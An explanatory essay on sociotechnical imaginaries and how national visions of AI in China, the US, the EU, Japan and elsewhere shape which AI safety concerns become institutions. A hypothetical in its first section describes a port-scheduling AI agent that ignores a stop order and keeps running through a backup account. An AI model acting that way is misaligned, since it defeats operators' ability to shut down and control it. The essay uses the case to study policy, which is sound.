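# How national visions of technology shape which AI safety concerns become institutions

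## What is a sociotechnical imaginary?

China, the United States, the European Union and Japan have AI policies that deal with similar systems: chatbots, image generators and software agents that carry out tasks on their own. But their institutions focus on different dangers. The European Union passed a law in 2024 that rests largely on product safety and fundamental rights. China's internet regulator vets public chatbots for politically forbidden content, among other things. The United States set up a small office in the Department of Commerce to test advanced models by agreement with the companies. Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and contains no fines.

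One possible explanation is that people in each place have a different picture of what AI is for. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), the field that examines how science and society shape each other, call such a picture a sociotechnical imaginary, meaning a vision of a desirable future reached through science and technology that is widely shared, publicly acted out and built into institutions. Officials who see AI as a means of national revival may worry most about falling behind, while those who see it as a powerful force that somebody has to restrain may worry more about how to restrain it. Whether AI institutions come about this way is an open question, and there are other serious explanations, such as differences in industry and legal tradition.

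### The definition and how it changed

The term grew out of a Harvard research project that Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling proposed in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*. They planned to spend two years, starting in July 2007, comparing how the United States, South Korea and Germany handled nuclear power, stem cells and nanotechnology. They would ask which futures each country's policymakers wanted, which pasts they hoped to leave behind, who stood to win or lose, and how much say the public had.

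The founding paper, *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009), defined imaginaries as shared pictures of social life and order that are reflected in "the design and fulfillment of nation-specific scientific and/or ...". The state was central to this version. Richter (2026) points out in *Negotiating the future of AI* that Jasanoff and Kim tied imaginaries to active uses of state power, such as choosing priorities and allocating funds. They also held that an imaginary both describes a future that people can reach and prescribes it as one they ought to reach.

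In *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), a volume she edited with Kim, Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions rest on a shared understanding of social life that science and technology can bring about and that in turn supports their advance. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 papers that use the concept, identifies two advances in this version. The first is that companies, social movements and professional societies can also hold imaginaries. The second is a framework for studying how imaginaries differ between political regimes, over time and across space, and how they bear on people's identities.

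The most important words for explaining institutions are "institutionally stabilized", which set a usefully high bar. A single person's plan does not qualify. The Harvard STS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* reserves the word "imaginary" for visions that other people adopt and start working to realize. Researchers call the earlier stage, when only a small elite group holds the vision, a vanguard vision. Many never get further. Hendriks and colleagues cite work on Sweden, where technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air won over technical experts and some policymakers but resonated little with wider society. A forecast that circulates inside one AI company would likewise be a vanguard vision until others act on it.

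### The atom in the United States and South Korea

Jasanoff and Kim developed the concept by studying nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. People in both countries had long linked nuclear power to their idea of the nation, but in very different ways.

In the United States, the state presented itself as the responsible regulator of nuclear power, a technology that might run away, and the key word was containment. In this vision, the atom is dangerous by nature, the thing to fear is an accident that gets out, and the government's job is to hold it in. *The governance of sociotechnical transformations to sustainability* (Beck, Jasanoff and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the American case along these lines. It lists runaway accidents and catastrophic damage as the risk, and the control of radiation as the focus of policy. The disputes concern experts' numerical risk assessments,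 and some of these disputes end in court. An American who opposed a reactor could thus argue that the containment might fail. Protesters and regulators could disagree about the odds of failure while agreeing that this was the question. Congress created roughly the institution one would expect from this vision in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and policed nuclear power, and gave the policing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

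The omissions from the American picture are harder to see. Jasanoff and Kim examined them in a later paper on energy policy, whose abstract appears in the Harvard STS Program's *Work in Progress*. They argued that the United States privatized the benefits and nationalized the risks of nuclear power, coal and biofuels. Because the state underwrote the financial losses, the public mostly stopped noticing them, though it remained aware of radiation.

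South Korea's dominant vision of nuclear power was "atoms for development". The state imported nuclear technology and worked it into its own scientific and political practice, primarily as a way for a poor country to become rich. Under this vision, the main danger would be failing to master the technology or depending on foreigners for it, and an accident abroad would seem like another country's setback. South Korea's first commercial reactor started up in 1978, a year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the country kept building after that accident and after Chernobyl in 1986. The United States issued no construction licences for new reactors between 1978 and 2012. Jasanoff and Kim argue that the two countries' visions underpinned these very different responses to accidents and to the anti-nuclear movement. But American orders had already slumped over costs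 before 1979, so fear of losing control of nuclear technology cannot explain the whole difference.

The Korean vision largely left out the people who were to live beside the nuclear facilities. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* covers the 2003–2005 fight over a nuclear waste repository in Buan, a rural town in the southwest. It compares the accounts of nuclear experts, environmental activists and residents for and against the site, and concludes that the residents' visions remained marginal in nuclear decisions. Opponents in Buan faced not only a safety calculation but also a national project, which seems harder to argue against. South Korea gained an independent nuclear safety commission only in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan.

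The same habit of mind appeared in biology. In 2005 South Koreans learned that Hwang Woo-Suk, a celebrated stem cell scientist, had fabricated results and broken ethical rules. In one poll that Jasanoff and colleagues cite, nearly 70 percent still wanted to give Hwang's team a second chance if it had the "indigenous technology" to produce embryos by cloning. Jasanoff and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the public saw the affair through national aspiration, rather than simply missing the ethical problem. A poll taken during a scandal is weak evidence of a lasting vision, but it suggests that people outside government ministries shared the vision.

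This evidence is probably only suggestive. The nuclear comparison has just two cases, and South Korea's authoritarian rule until 1987 is enough to explain weak protest before then. Beck and colleagues discuss a better-matched pair, Britain and Germany, both democracies under the rule of law. Germany turned to renewables while Britain planned a nuclear revival. For Germany, they list irresponsible and catastrophic damage as the risk and greater transparency as the policy focus. For Britain, they list the balance of costs and benefits, and maintaining a nuclear industry that also matters to the military. They suspect that the two societies differ in what state and citizens expect of each other. But they also warn that several imaginaries compete within any one country, and that simple national contrasts can hide this competition.

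### What an imaginary is not

The word stretches easily, so it helps to set it against its neighbours.

A risk framing is a description of a danger that specifies what is threatened, who is responsible and what remedy fits. An example is "A reactor leak is a radiation hazard, the operator is liable, and the remedy is a thicker dome." The Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* describes imaginaries as less explicit, issue-specific, goal-directed and politically accountable than problem frames. A researcher can find a framing in one paragraph of a bill but has to piece an imaginary together from speeches, budgets, court rulings and the things a country builds.

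Media narratives consist mainly of words and images, while imaginaries also involve the use of state power and the management of dissent. Newspaper stories about killer robots therefore do not amount to an imaginary unless somebody starts spending or legislating because of them. Richter similarly draws the line at the commitment of resources, and cites Bareis and Katzenbach, who in 2021 had already separated narratives from imaginaries in national AI policies. Some stories do become part of imaginaries. The Harvard STS Program's *Methodological Pointers* gives *Frankenstein* and *Godzilla* as examples of fiction that shaped shared fears about technology.

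Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff* notes that Jasanoff also distinguishes imaginaries from ideology. One workable distinction is that an imaginary ties the good society to a technology, while an ideology, such as nationalism or faith in free markets, is a view of how to run a society with or without new technology. The same ideology can therefore support several imaginaries. One nationalist might want nuclear reactors as a sign of independence, while another might reject them because the fuel comes from abroad.

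National culture is broader than a sociotechnical imaginary and slower to change. Jasanoff calls imaginaries "temporally situated", meaning that they belong to a period, and the people of Buan shared a culture with the officials they fought. The distinction matters because "their culture is like that" can explain any policy after the fact. Below, "national vision" means a country's dominant sociotechnical imaginary of AI, which may have rivals. For convenience, the European Union counts as a country.

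Even with these distinctions, parts of the concept remain unclear. Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, finds it unclear in what sense an imaginary is a single thing and who possesses it. Matthew Paskins, reviewing the 2015 volume for the British Society for Literature and Science (BSLS) in *Jasanoff, Sheila and Sang-Hyun Kim (eds), Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2017), could not tell whether imaginaries are positions that people argue over or limits on what anyone can imagine. Official documents are the easiest evidence to get, but the Harvard STS Program itself cautions that they favour the imaginations of elites. Someone who reads only government strategies may therefore mistake a government's vision for the whole country's.

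### From a vision to an institution

Jasanoff describes four phases in the life of an imaginary, which the BSLS review sets out. It begins in an elite group, becomes embedded in objects and cultural goods, often meets resistance, and then extends to new settings. These phases describe how a vision grows, but not how it would turn one worry, rather than another, into an institutionalized concern, meaning a worry that has taken a lasting form such as an agency, a budget, a legal duty, a standard or a required test. Explaining that requires a chain of steps, each of which could fail. The four steps below borrow from the headings that Beck and colleagues used for nuclear power: how a country frames the risk, where policy focuses, what people dispute and how the dispute ends.

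Suppose a port operator uses an AI agent to schedule its cranes. One night the engineers order the agent to stop for maintenance, but it keeps working for forty minutes through a second account it held for backups. Nobody gets hurt, and two ships leave late. The same thing happens in the same week in two fictional countries, Norland and Sorland. In Norland, ministers, schoolbooks and television dramas present AI as the way an ageing population will keep its ports and hospitals running. In Sorland, they present it as a powerful force that a responsible state keeps under human control.

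1. *Which dangers people notice.* Norland's newspapers report a delay, and the transport minister asks how often the cranes stand idle. In Sorland the headline is that the machine did not stop when told to. The facts are identical, and each public has picked out the part that threatens the future it was hoping for.

2. *Who counts as an expert.* Norland's parliament calls port engineers and logistics economists, since they know about delays. Sorland's calls computer scientists who study why software agents work around instructions. Each group finds more of the problem it has trained to find, so the gap from the first step widens.

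3. *Which ministry takes the file.* In Norland the file goes to the industry ministry, whose staff earn promotion when ports adopt AI. In Sorland it goes to the interior ministry, whose staff get the blame when something escapes. This step may matter most, because ministries rarely hand a file back.

4. *What powers and tests follow.* Norland publishes a guideline on reliable scheduling and a quality mark for firms that follow it. This is soft law: guidelines, standards and voluntary commitments that carry no legal penalty. Sorland requires every such agent to pass a shutdown test before use, and an inspector can ban those that fail.

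Ten years later, officials in Norland measure idle time, officials in Sorland measure compliance with a stop command, and each group thinks its own measure is the obvious one.

The story is neat because it is invented. In a real country like Norland, the interior ministry might take charge of the issue because it had spare staff, or a foreign shipping line might demand the shutdown test as a condition of docking. Norland would then have Sorland's institution without sharing its vision. Such cases would count against the theory, so a test has to look for them.

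### Two claims to test

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The two overlap, but either can happen without the other. The port in the example lost control of its agent for forty minutes, and nobody's survival was at stake. People could also cause extinction by using an obedient system to design a weapon. The worry that connects the two is that a system far more capable than people, with aims its makers did not intend, might gain power that nobody could take back.

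This worry is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model of 2023 is therefore an ordinary one now. The institution that governments have most often linked with frontier AI is the AI safety institute (AISI), a government-backed body that tests advanced AI or writes guidance on its risks, usually without power to punish. Britain founded the first in November 2023 and others followed. These institutes share a name, but their purposes could differ as much as those of three countries that adopted the "same" model of innovation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a case Hendriks and colleagues recount. In Britain the model became a local cluster around Cambridge University, in Portugal a nationwide network to catch up with richer countries, and in Singapore part of a strategy of global alliances.

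One claim to test is that national visions predict institutions. Someone who knew a country's vision, but nothing about its industry or legal system, should be able to predict better than chance which AI dangers will get an agency, a law or a required test there. The evidence for the vision has to predate the institution. Otherwise, the institution is being used as evidence for the vision that is supposed to explain it. The people who developed the concept claim less for it than this. According to the Harvard STS Program, interpretive comparison does not necessarily aim to find causal connections that hold across cases. Beck and colleagues go further and treat visions of the future as something to be explained, which develops within the projects the visions justify. If they are right, a vision and an institution may match closely even though neither came first.

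The other claim is that visions predict how open officials, experts and the public are to existential-risk arguments. In the simplest version, people in a country with a containment vision will take these arguments seriously because they already know stories about runaway machines, while people in a country with a development vision will see them as a distraction or a foreign attempt to slow the country down. The reverse could also be true, since a government that expects AI to transform everything has more reason than most to believe that it could also destroy everything. The theory gives limited help here because Jasanoff built it around desirable futures. A broader formula of hers, which CASTAC (2024) quotes, adds "resistance against the undesirable", and human extinction would certainly qualify. The two claims are also separate, because most of a country's citizens might find extinction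 by AI plausible while no ministry works on it.

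## What do comparisons of national AI strategies find?

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out what AI is for, what to fund and what to guard against. If a country has a dominant vision of AI, its strategy is the obvious place to look for it. More than 80 countries published one between 2017 and mid-2025. Some researchers read a handful of these documents closely, and others use software to sort dozens or hundreds by topic. They mostly find that governments describe AI in similar ways. The researchers agree less about how governments differ, partly because they chose different documents.

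### One story, four political orders

Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, compared 14 documents: five from the United States and three each from China, France and Germany. All but one dated from 2017 to 2020. A document qualified if a government had officially labelled it an AI strategy and it contained some policy measures. They read the documents without sorting them by country, marked recurring themes, and then examined how the themes fitted together into an argument.

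The four governments argue in almost the same way. They say that AI is coming, either as a break with all earlier history or as the latest in a line of industrial revolutions. Rival countries are pursuing it, they argue, so a country that hesitates will lose wealth and security. German officials wrote that in digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". The governments also say that the outcome is uncertain and that the nation therefore needs leadership. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this call for leadership fits badly with the claim that AI is coming, because if AI is a force that sweeps over societies, it is hard to see what leaders could steer.

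The strategies differ in the political order that each government attaches to AI. Chinese officials described AI as a means of monitoring society and keeping it stable, while the Trump administration described it as a triumph of free markets and American workers. The French government described a humanist project that would protect democracy from technological control, and the German government described a manufacturing strength tied to constitutional values such as self-determination. The theory of imaginaries depends on contrasts like these, since each vision makes a different failure look worst. But Bareis and Katzenbach did not systematically compare which dangers each government named, so the link between a government's vision and its worries remains a guess.

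Bareis and Katzenbach also call the strategies "performative", meaning that they help bring about what they describe. A registrar's words marry a couple immediately, but an AI strategy works more slowly. For example, a minister might announce that the country will lead the world in medical AI. The ministry could then open a fund, universities hire people who can apply to it, a regulator write rules for hospital data, and companies join an advisory council. Five years later, all of them would have a stake in medical AI, making it harder for the next minister to drop. Bareis and Katzenbach call this possible end point lock-in.

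Their evidence for lock-in is weaker than their evidence for the shared story. They took the idea of lock-in from earlier research on technological expectations. They deliberately focused more on how the arguments were structured than on the funding and regulation that governments announced, and they did not track whether any budget outlasted the enthusiasm. They also note that the American stance on AI changed substantially after the 2016 election, which suggests that a government can abandon such a commitment fairly quickly.

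### Two ideas of a good AI society

Hine and Floridi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, studied only two countries but used a much larger set of documents: 16 American, four Chinese national, and 28 from Chinese provinces and cities. They examined what kind of AI-enabled society, or "Good AI Society", each government's policy documents endorse. They combined close reading with software that counted words, scored emotional tone and picked out the terms that set one document apart from the rest.

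The Chinese vision is of a harmonious society in which the state sets the direction and AI brings rapid innovation without upsetting social stability. The American vision always includes free markets and faith in American inventiveness, but its intended beneficiaries changed with the president. Obama's officials stressed a diverse population, Trump's stressed American leadership and loosely defined "American values", and Biden's combined the two while openly naming China as the rival.

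China's vision looks steadier than America's, but part of the difference may come from the sample. Seven words ranked among the most distinctive in at least three quarters of the Chinese documents, while no word did so in the American ones. The comparison appears to use the four national Chinese documents. If so, a word had to reach that rank in three Chinese documents, compared with twelve of the sixteen American ones. The Chinese documents also came from a single ruling party, while the American ones came from three administrations and from Congress. Even within the Trump years, two congressional documents used ethical terms significantly more often than Trump's 2019 executive order on AI did.

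Word counts can also mislead because they miss rivals that a document doesn't name. Only one of the four Chinese national documents mentions the United States, eight times in all, while the full report of an American commission on AI and national security mentions China 205 times. Yet Bareis and Katzenbach quote the 2017 Chinese development plan, one of the documents Hine and Floridi counted, as calling AI "a new focus of international competition", so its drafters evidently had rivals in mind.

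A vision has to be shared to count as an imaginary, and it is hard to tell from the local Chinese documents whether officials share one. Hine and Floridi found more than 400 close matches between the local plans and a national action plan. Some local governments had copied whole passages, including one on healthcare research that appears in the plans of both Shenzhen and Nansha. The matching text could mean that officials across China hold the same vision, but it is equally consistent with officials wanting to show loyalty to Beijing with as little work as possible.

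Hine and Floridi explain the two visions through the Protestant work ethic and Confucian ideas of harmony. This seems to be the weakest part of their paper. Centuries-old traditions cannot easily explain why American documents changed so much between 2016 and 2021, and Hine and Floridi concede that China's wish to lead the world is hard to reconcile with Confucianism's inward focus.

### Rival visions inside each country

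Strategies mostly record what governments want. To find out what other people want, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng (2025) interviewed 40 experts in the United States, China and Germany. In Germany and the United States, the experts came from industry, government, universities, the media and civil society. The researchers asked interviewees, among other things, how they understood AI, what they hoped to achieve with it and where they thought it was going. The researchers identified three dominant visions in each country.

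| Country | Vision | Who advances it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | A race for digital sovereignty, run through well-regulated innovation | Government, industry associations, NGOs |
| Germany | AI as a tool under human control | Academics, with NGOs and parts of industry |
| Germany | Cooperation across sectors and borders to stay competitive | Industry, allied advocacy groups, unions |
| United States | A race for global dominance | Government and industry lobbyists |
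| United States | AI as the key technology of the future, with companies regulating themselves | Industry |
| United States | AI as a tool for which people are responsible | Academics, NGOs, industry researchers, journalists |
| China | AI as a trustworthy solution to most social problems | Many kinds of stakeholder |
| China | A stumbling AI superpower, short of chips and breakthroughs | Interviewees from industry and universities |
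| China | A tech culture that chases quick returns and does lasting harm | Interviewees from industry and universities |

The idea of an AI race appears in all three countries, along with a fear of falling behind. Similar groups of people in Germany and the United States see AI as a tool. One American interviewee compared it to a hammer, which does nothing by itself. A professor in Berlin and one in California may therefore agree with each other more than with their own governments.

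A country seems to have several national visions of AI, and the dominant one is the one the state currently backs with money and laws. But evidence for a vision has to predate the institution it is supposed to explain, so researchers need another sign of dominance, such as a party programme or a series of budget speeches.

The Chinese interviews probably understate disagreement, because they include no NGOs and the journalists who were approached declined. The researchers also used a looser definition than Jasanoff's. Theirs covers undesirable futures and does not require that a vision has become part of any institution. The Chinese complaint about quick returns is hardly a vision of the future. A stricter definition would leave fewer than nine visions, though probably still more than one per country.

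None of the nine visions centres on extinction or loss of control. The German vision of human control comes closest, but its supporters mostly treat control as something people already have and should keep, and they want the public to think less about *Terminator*. Forty interviews cannot show that the worry is rare, but they suggest that most of these experts did not focus on it when asked about the future of AI.

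### Do stories about risk close off options?

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that narratives about AI risk help one vision gain ground on others by making certain policies look like the only ones available. They analysed three manifestos rather than national strategies. One came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless governments stop its development. Another came from Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist who sees technology and free markets as the source of human progress. The third came from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on the harm AI already does to marginalised people.

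Oldenburg and Papyshev read MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR as each treating the future as settled unless people adopt one particular remedy. For MIRI the remedy is a global "off switch" for AI development, for Andreessen it is freedom from regulation, and for DAIR it is community control over research, including the right to refuse to build a system. Policymakers who accept one of these stories will tend to overlook everything else. Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer governments to try out rules on a small scale, record what goes wrong and adjust.

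This is partly convincing, because the way people describe a danger tends to imply a particular remedy. A complaints office can't prevent extinction, and someone turned down by a biased hiring program wouldn't be helped by an off switch for frontier research.

The argument is much weaker when it moves from manifestos to governments. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, and their policy examples give it only mixed support. They describe Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, as working on loss of control and also on nearer problems such as bias. So a government that took catastrophic risk seriously also worked on other concerns. In the United States, they describe a 2023 executive order that tied oversight to the computing power used in training, followed by a new administration that saw regulation as an obstacle.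 If the earlier vision narrowed the policy options, it did so only briefly. They also see determinism in the EU AI Act because it sorts systems by risk in advance. But governments have required advance approval of medicines and aircraft for decades, for reasons unrelated to any vision of AI.

Their charge of determinism is also too broad. A doctor who tells a patient "you will die without surgery" still leaves the patient a choice. MIRI's claim has the same form, so a critic would have to show that MIRI is wrong about the danger or that there are other ways to avoid it. Learning from incidents is one alternative, but it works poorly if the first serious incident leaves no chance to recover. Oldenburg and Papyshev raise this objection themselves and leave it open. Testing their main claim would require finding out which options officials considered, which they dropped, and whether they dropped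 them because of a story about risk.

### Which document speaks for a country?

Researchers who want to compare many countries usually have to pick one document for each. For *How countries write their AI futures* (2026), Antoine and Chalmers took the latest flagship strategy of each of 56 countries from x.Machina, a public AI policy database they founded. They scored each text on eight themes (ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate) and grouped countries with similar scores into four types.

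The groups do not match the usual American, European and Chinese models. China is in the same group as Japan, India and Estonia, and the United States is in the same group as Sweden, Brazil and Bangladesh. EU countries are split across groups even though the same EU AI Act applies to all of them. France and Germany are in a group that leans more towards ethics and regulation, while Austria, Belgium, Denmark and Italy are in the same group as the United States.

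According to Antoine and Chalmers, the American result depends on which document a researcher uses. They used the 2025 Action Plan, a broad policy programme. They note that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026, a shorter and narrower text, would put the country elsewhere on their map, though they don't specify where. The same administration issued both documents within a year.

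The same problem affects the older comparisons. Bareis and Katzenbach's American set includes two Defense Department documents, while their Chinese set consists of a development plan, an industry action plan and a white paper on technical standards. Their French set includes a speech by President Macron. A presidential speech will sound grander than a standards paper in any country, so some of the apparent differences between countries may come from the kinds of document compared. Bareis and Katzenbach recognise this, and add that each country's choice of format is a product of its political institutions.

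A strategy's date also affects its content. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes a study that used software to group 12 national strategies by topic, and notes that these strategies focused more on leadership because they were among the earliest available. Differences between one country's 2018 strategy and another's 2025 strategy therefore partly reflect the seven years between them.

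Using more documents helps only somewhat. A report summarised by the Stimson Center covers 213 documents from 54 countries, and mixes national plans with reports from ministries and advisory commissions. According to the project's page at George Mason University, the leading AI countries, including China and Japan, have more distinct topics than others. But Antoine and Chalmers put China and Japan in the same group. Both results could be correct, since ministries that publish a lot will probably cover more unusual topics than their country's flagship strategy does.

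Another problem for studying AI safety is that the eight themes do not include it. If a government devoted a whole chapter to loss of control, that chapter would be scored under ethics or regulation, if at all.

### A check from Africa

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) rated African AI strategies on development and safety. It covered strategies and policy frameworks from 13 countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026. All 14 strategies scored high for their emphasis on development. On safety, Nigeria and Morocco scored high, six countries scored low, and the other five and the African Union fell in between.

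The simplest version of the theory predicts that a government that sees AI mainly as a route to prosperity will pay little attention to its dangers. This fits the six countries with low safety scores but not Nigeria, whose government links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy but also includes a formal risk assessment framework in its strategy. Every strategy scored "high" on development, so those scores can't explain why the safety scores differ. A finer scale might reveal differences in how the strategies treat development.

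The theory fits the evidence better on which types of danger governments discuss. Iluobe and Selvan found that strategies and speeches contained a fair amount about near-term harms, such as disinformation and biased algorithms, but very little about longer-term ones, such as the concentration of power and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. Governments short of money for hospitals and electricity may reasonably put distant risks last, although Iluobe and Selvan consider this explanation incomplete, partly because large technology companies also influence which issues get attention. Another possible explanation is that these countries mostly use frontier AI rather than build it, which could lead their governments to say little about longer-term harms whatever their vision of technology.

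Ethiopia's safety score also depends heavily on the choice of document. Its strategy scored medium-high, while its government's speeches scored low.

### From words to visions

National AI strategies are good evidence of the goals a government wants to present publicly. They are also dated, so researchers can use them as evidence of a vision that predates an institution. By choosing documents carefully, researchers can trace how a phrase spreads from the national government to the provinces, or see a new president drop a predecessor's theme.

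Policy documents can use similar ethical terms for different aims, which a program that only counts those terms would miss. Hine and Floridi compared what "trustworthy" AI meant to different bodies. For a European Union expert group, it meant AI that respects human rights and serves the common good. In a 2020 executive order by Trump, the purpose of public trust was to let federal agencies use more AI. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) cites work by Hälterlein, who found that the human-centred language of German AI policy operates within ordoliberalism, a German school of thought in which the state sets firm rules so that markets can work.

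What a strategy leaves out is even harder to interpret. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compared 117 policy and regulatory documents with the positions that countries hold in the AI supply chain. Governments tended to name familiar things such as large language models and to leave out materials, chip packaging and networking hardware. In some countries, the positions named in policy did not match those the country held. If officials can leave out parts of their own industry, they can also leave out a danger that a standards body or a defence ministry is already working on. Governments also sometimes write at length about risks and then hire nobody to deal with them. Whether Nigeria's risk framework amounts to more than a chapter in a strategy depends on who receives a budget, staff and the power to refuse a system, which a reader has to look for outside the strategy.

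## Do popular stories about AI shape policy?

If ordinary citizens share a national vision of AI, they probably got part of it from films, comics and novels, since far more people have seen *The Terminator* than have read a national AI strategy. A popular version of this idea is that Americans fear AI because they grew up with stories about murderous machines, while Japanese people welcome it because they grew up with stories about friendly ones. For this to explain an agency or a law, the stories would have to differ between countries, people's attitudes would have to differ in the same direction, and somebody in government would have to act on those attitudes.

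### Do the stories differ?

The contrast between American and Japanese robot stories is less clear across a longer list of works than in a famous pair like *The Terminator* and *Doraemon*. In both, a robot travels back in time. The robot in *The Terminator*, an American film, comes from 2029 to kill the woman whose son will lead the human resistance against the machines. In *Doraemon*, a Japanese children's manga, a robot cat comes from the 22nd century to help a lazy schoolboy with his homework and his bullies.

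| Work | What the artificial being does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* (Britain, 1818) | Kills its maker's brother, friend and bride | The maker abandoned it |
| *R.U.R.* (Czechoslovakia, 1920) | Artificial workers revolt and kill every human but one | A factory sold them as cheap labour and as soldiers |
| *Astro Boy* (Japan, 1952) | A robot boy with a conscience protects people | People mistreat robots |
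| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (United States and Britain, 1968) | A spaceship's computer kills most of the crew | The crew plan to disconnect it |
| *Doraemon* (Japan, 1969) | Lends a boy gadgets from the future | The boy misuses them |
| *The Terminator* (United States, 1984) | A defence network starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors | The military gave it control of the weapons |
| *The Wandering Earth* (China, 2019) | A space station's computer decides to abandon the Earth | It trusts a calculation that the heroes reject |

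Loss of control appears in American, European and Chinese works. Human extinction is rarer. *R.U.R.*, the Czech play by Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot", goes furthest towards depicting it, and a Tokyo theatre staged the play as early as 1924. In both *R.U.R.* and *Frankenstein*, the makers bring disaster on themselves, a theme that resembles the European Union's interest in holding manufacturers responsible. But the theme isn't only European, since the makers of the defence network in the American film *The Terminator* should also have known better.

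It is easy to find counterexamples to the usual contrast between friendly Japanese robots and dangerous American ones. Osamu Tezuka, who drew *Astro Boy*, also drew *Phoenix*, and in one part of it the computers that govern rival underground cities start a nuclear war that kills almost everyone. Friendly American machines include R2-D2, WALL-E and the Terminator that protects the boy in *Terminator 2*. In *Uncanny Valets*, Rees adds *The Electric Grandmother*, an American television film in which a bereaved family buys an android to mother the children. Someone who knew only *Phoenix* and *The Electric Grandmother* would draw the opposite contrast between the two countries.

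The widest comparison is *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal. Its 25 chapters cover subjects from French and Soviet fiction to Indigenous data sovereignty and Singapore. Many of them complicate the idea that a country has a single attitude toward AI. The chapter on Soviet science fiction, for example, deals with both "the evil robot and the funny robot". The book came out of a research project that ran from 2018 to 2022, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists DeepMind's ethics unit among the funders.

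The book's publisher also writes that Hollywood dominates how people see AI in the English-speaking West "and beyond". Chinese and Japanese audiences watched *The Terminator* too, so the stories a country produces are a poor guide to the stories its people know. This is a serious problem for explaining a country's policy by its fiction.

### Chinese fiction and Chinese philosophy

Chinese science fiction has had a national purpose almost from the start. openDemocracy traces it to Liang Qichao, a reformer exiled in Japan, whose unfinished novel *The Future of New China* presented the country as a coming superpower in order to lift its people's spirits and interest them in science. Chinese AI strategies today contain quite a similar vision.

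Stories about intelligent machines were less patriotic. *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions*, the Berggruen Institute's account of a 2020 seminar, reports the scholar Wu Yan's description of the robots and "electronic brains" in earlier stories as obedient, educational servants. Between 1978 and 1983, writers began to ask what moral rules machines should follow, and later generations worried about machines that hide their intentions or rebel. Since 1984, many stories have depicted competition between humans and their successors. Wu and the other keynote speaker, Sanfeng, also wrote the chapters on Chinese science fiction in *Imagining AI*.

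The novelists at the seminar had worries much like those heard in the West. Baoshu would not rule out an AI that far surpasses the human mind, and found the prospect dreadful. Fei Dao thought humans and AI might develop such different values that they would find it extremely difficult to trust each other. The writers did not claim a separate tradition either. Xia Jia denied that there is any essential "Chineseness" in the genre, and Chen Qiufan said that a whole generation of Chinese authors began by imitating Western ones. Shine's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future* describes a Chinese anthology of 14 stories in which AI is sometimes a destroyer and sometimes an innocent creature.

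Liu Cixin, China's best-known science fiction writer, has made human extinction a familiar idea to millions of readers, but mostly from causes other than AI. The threat is an alien fleet in *The Three-Body Problem* and a dying sun in his story *The Wandering Earth*. In the film adaptation of *The Wandering Earth*, people fit the planet with engines and steer it away. Viewers might conclude that humanity can survive even the worst danger if everyone works together under firm direction. That lesson would differ from that of *The Terminator*, but nobody seems to have tested whether viewers draw it.

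Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, looks to older traditions instead of fiction to explain why China has panicked less than the West about existential risk. In Song's account, Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humans above the rest of nature, so a more capable being is less of an insult. Daoist tradition already includes many immortals, and AI could be another kind of super-being. The *I Ching*, an ancient classic, treats constant change as normal. All three schools also teach people to examine themselves first, so the question becomes whether humans are good enough to build a good machine.

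These are reasons to feel calm about AI, but they don't show that it is safe. A Daoist could be at ease with a superior being that then took control of the power grid. Song also mentions a much simpler explanation for the calm: many Chinese philosophers do not expect machines to become more intelligent than people. Many Western sceptics agree, and they reach that view without drawing on the *I Ching*.

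The same traditions can support the opposite policy. Song writes that respect for natural ways of life may sometimes require people to suppress AI, because it is not a natural development. Big Think objects that early followers of the schools Song cites often criticized machines. In the *Zhuangzi*, a founding text of Daoism, an old gardener refuses a labour-saving device for drawing water, saying that people who use machines end up with machine hearts. If one tradition can justify both befriending and banning AI, knowing the tradition does not help much in predicting the law.

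### Are Japanese people unusually fond of robots?

The usual explanation for Japan is also partly religious. As Rees describes it, cultures that grew out of monotheism draw a sharp line between humans and everything else, so a machine that seems to think threatens humans' special status. Where people can accept that an animal or a place has a spirit, as in Shinto, they can accept that a machine has one too. Japan also has a 400-year history of mechanical puppets, and automation became a source of pride after the Second World War. Buddhist priests have held funerals for robot dogs whose manufacturer had stopped supporting them.

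The best-known tests of this belief do not support it. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of People's Culture and Prior Experiences with Aibo on Their Attitude towards Robots*, surveyed 467 people in seven countries. The 14 questions covered interacting with robots, the social influence of robots, and emotions in dealing with them. The Americans had the most positive attitudes and the Mexicans the most negative. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests.

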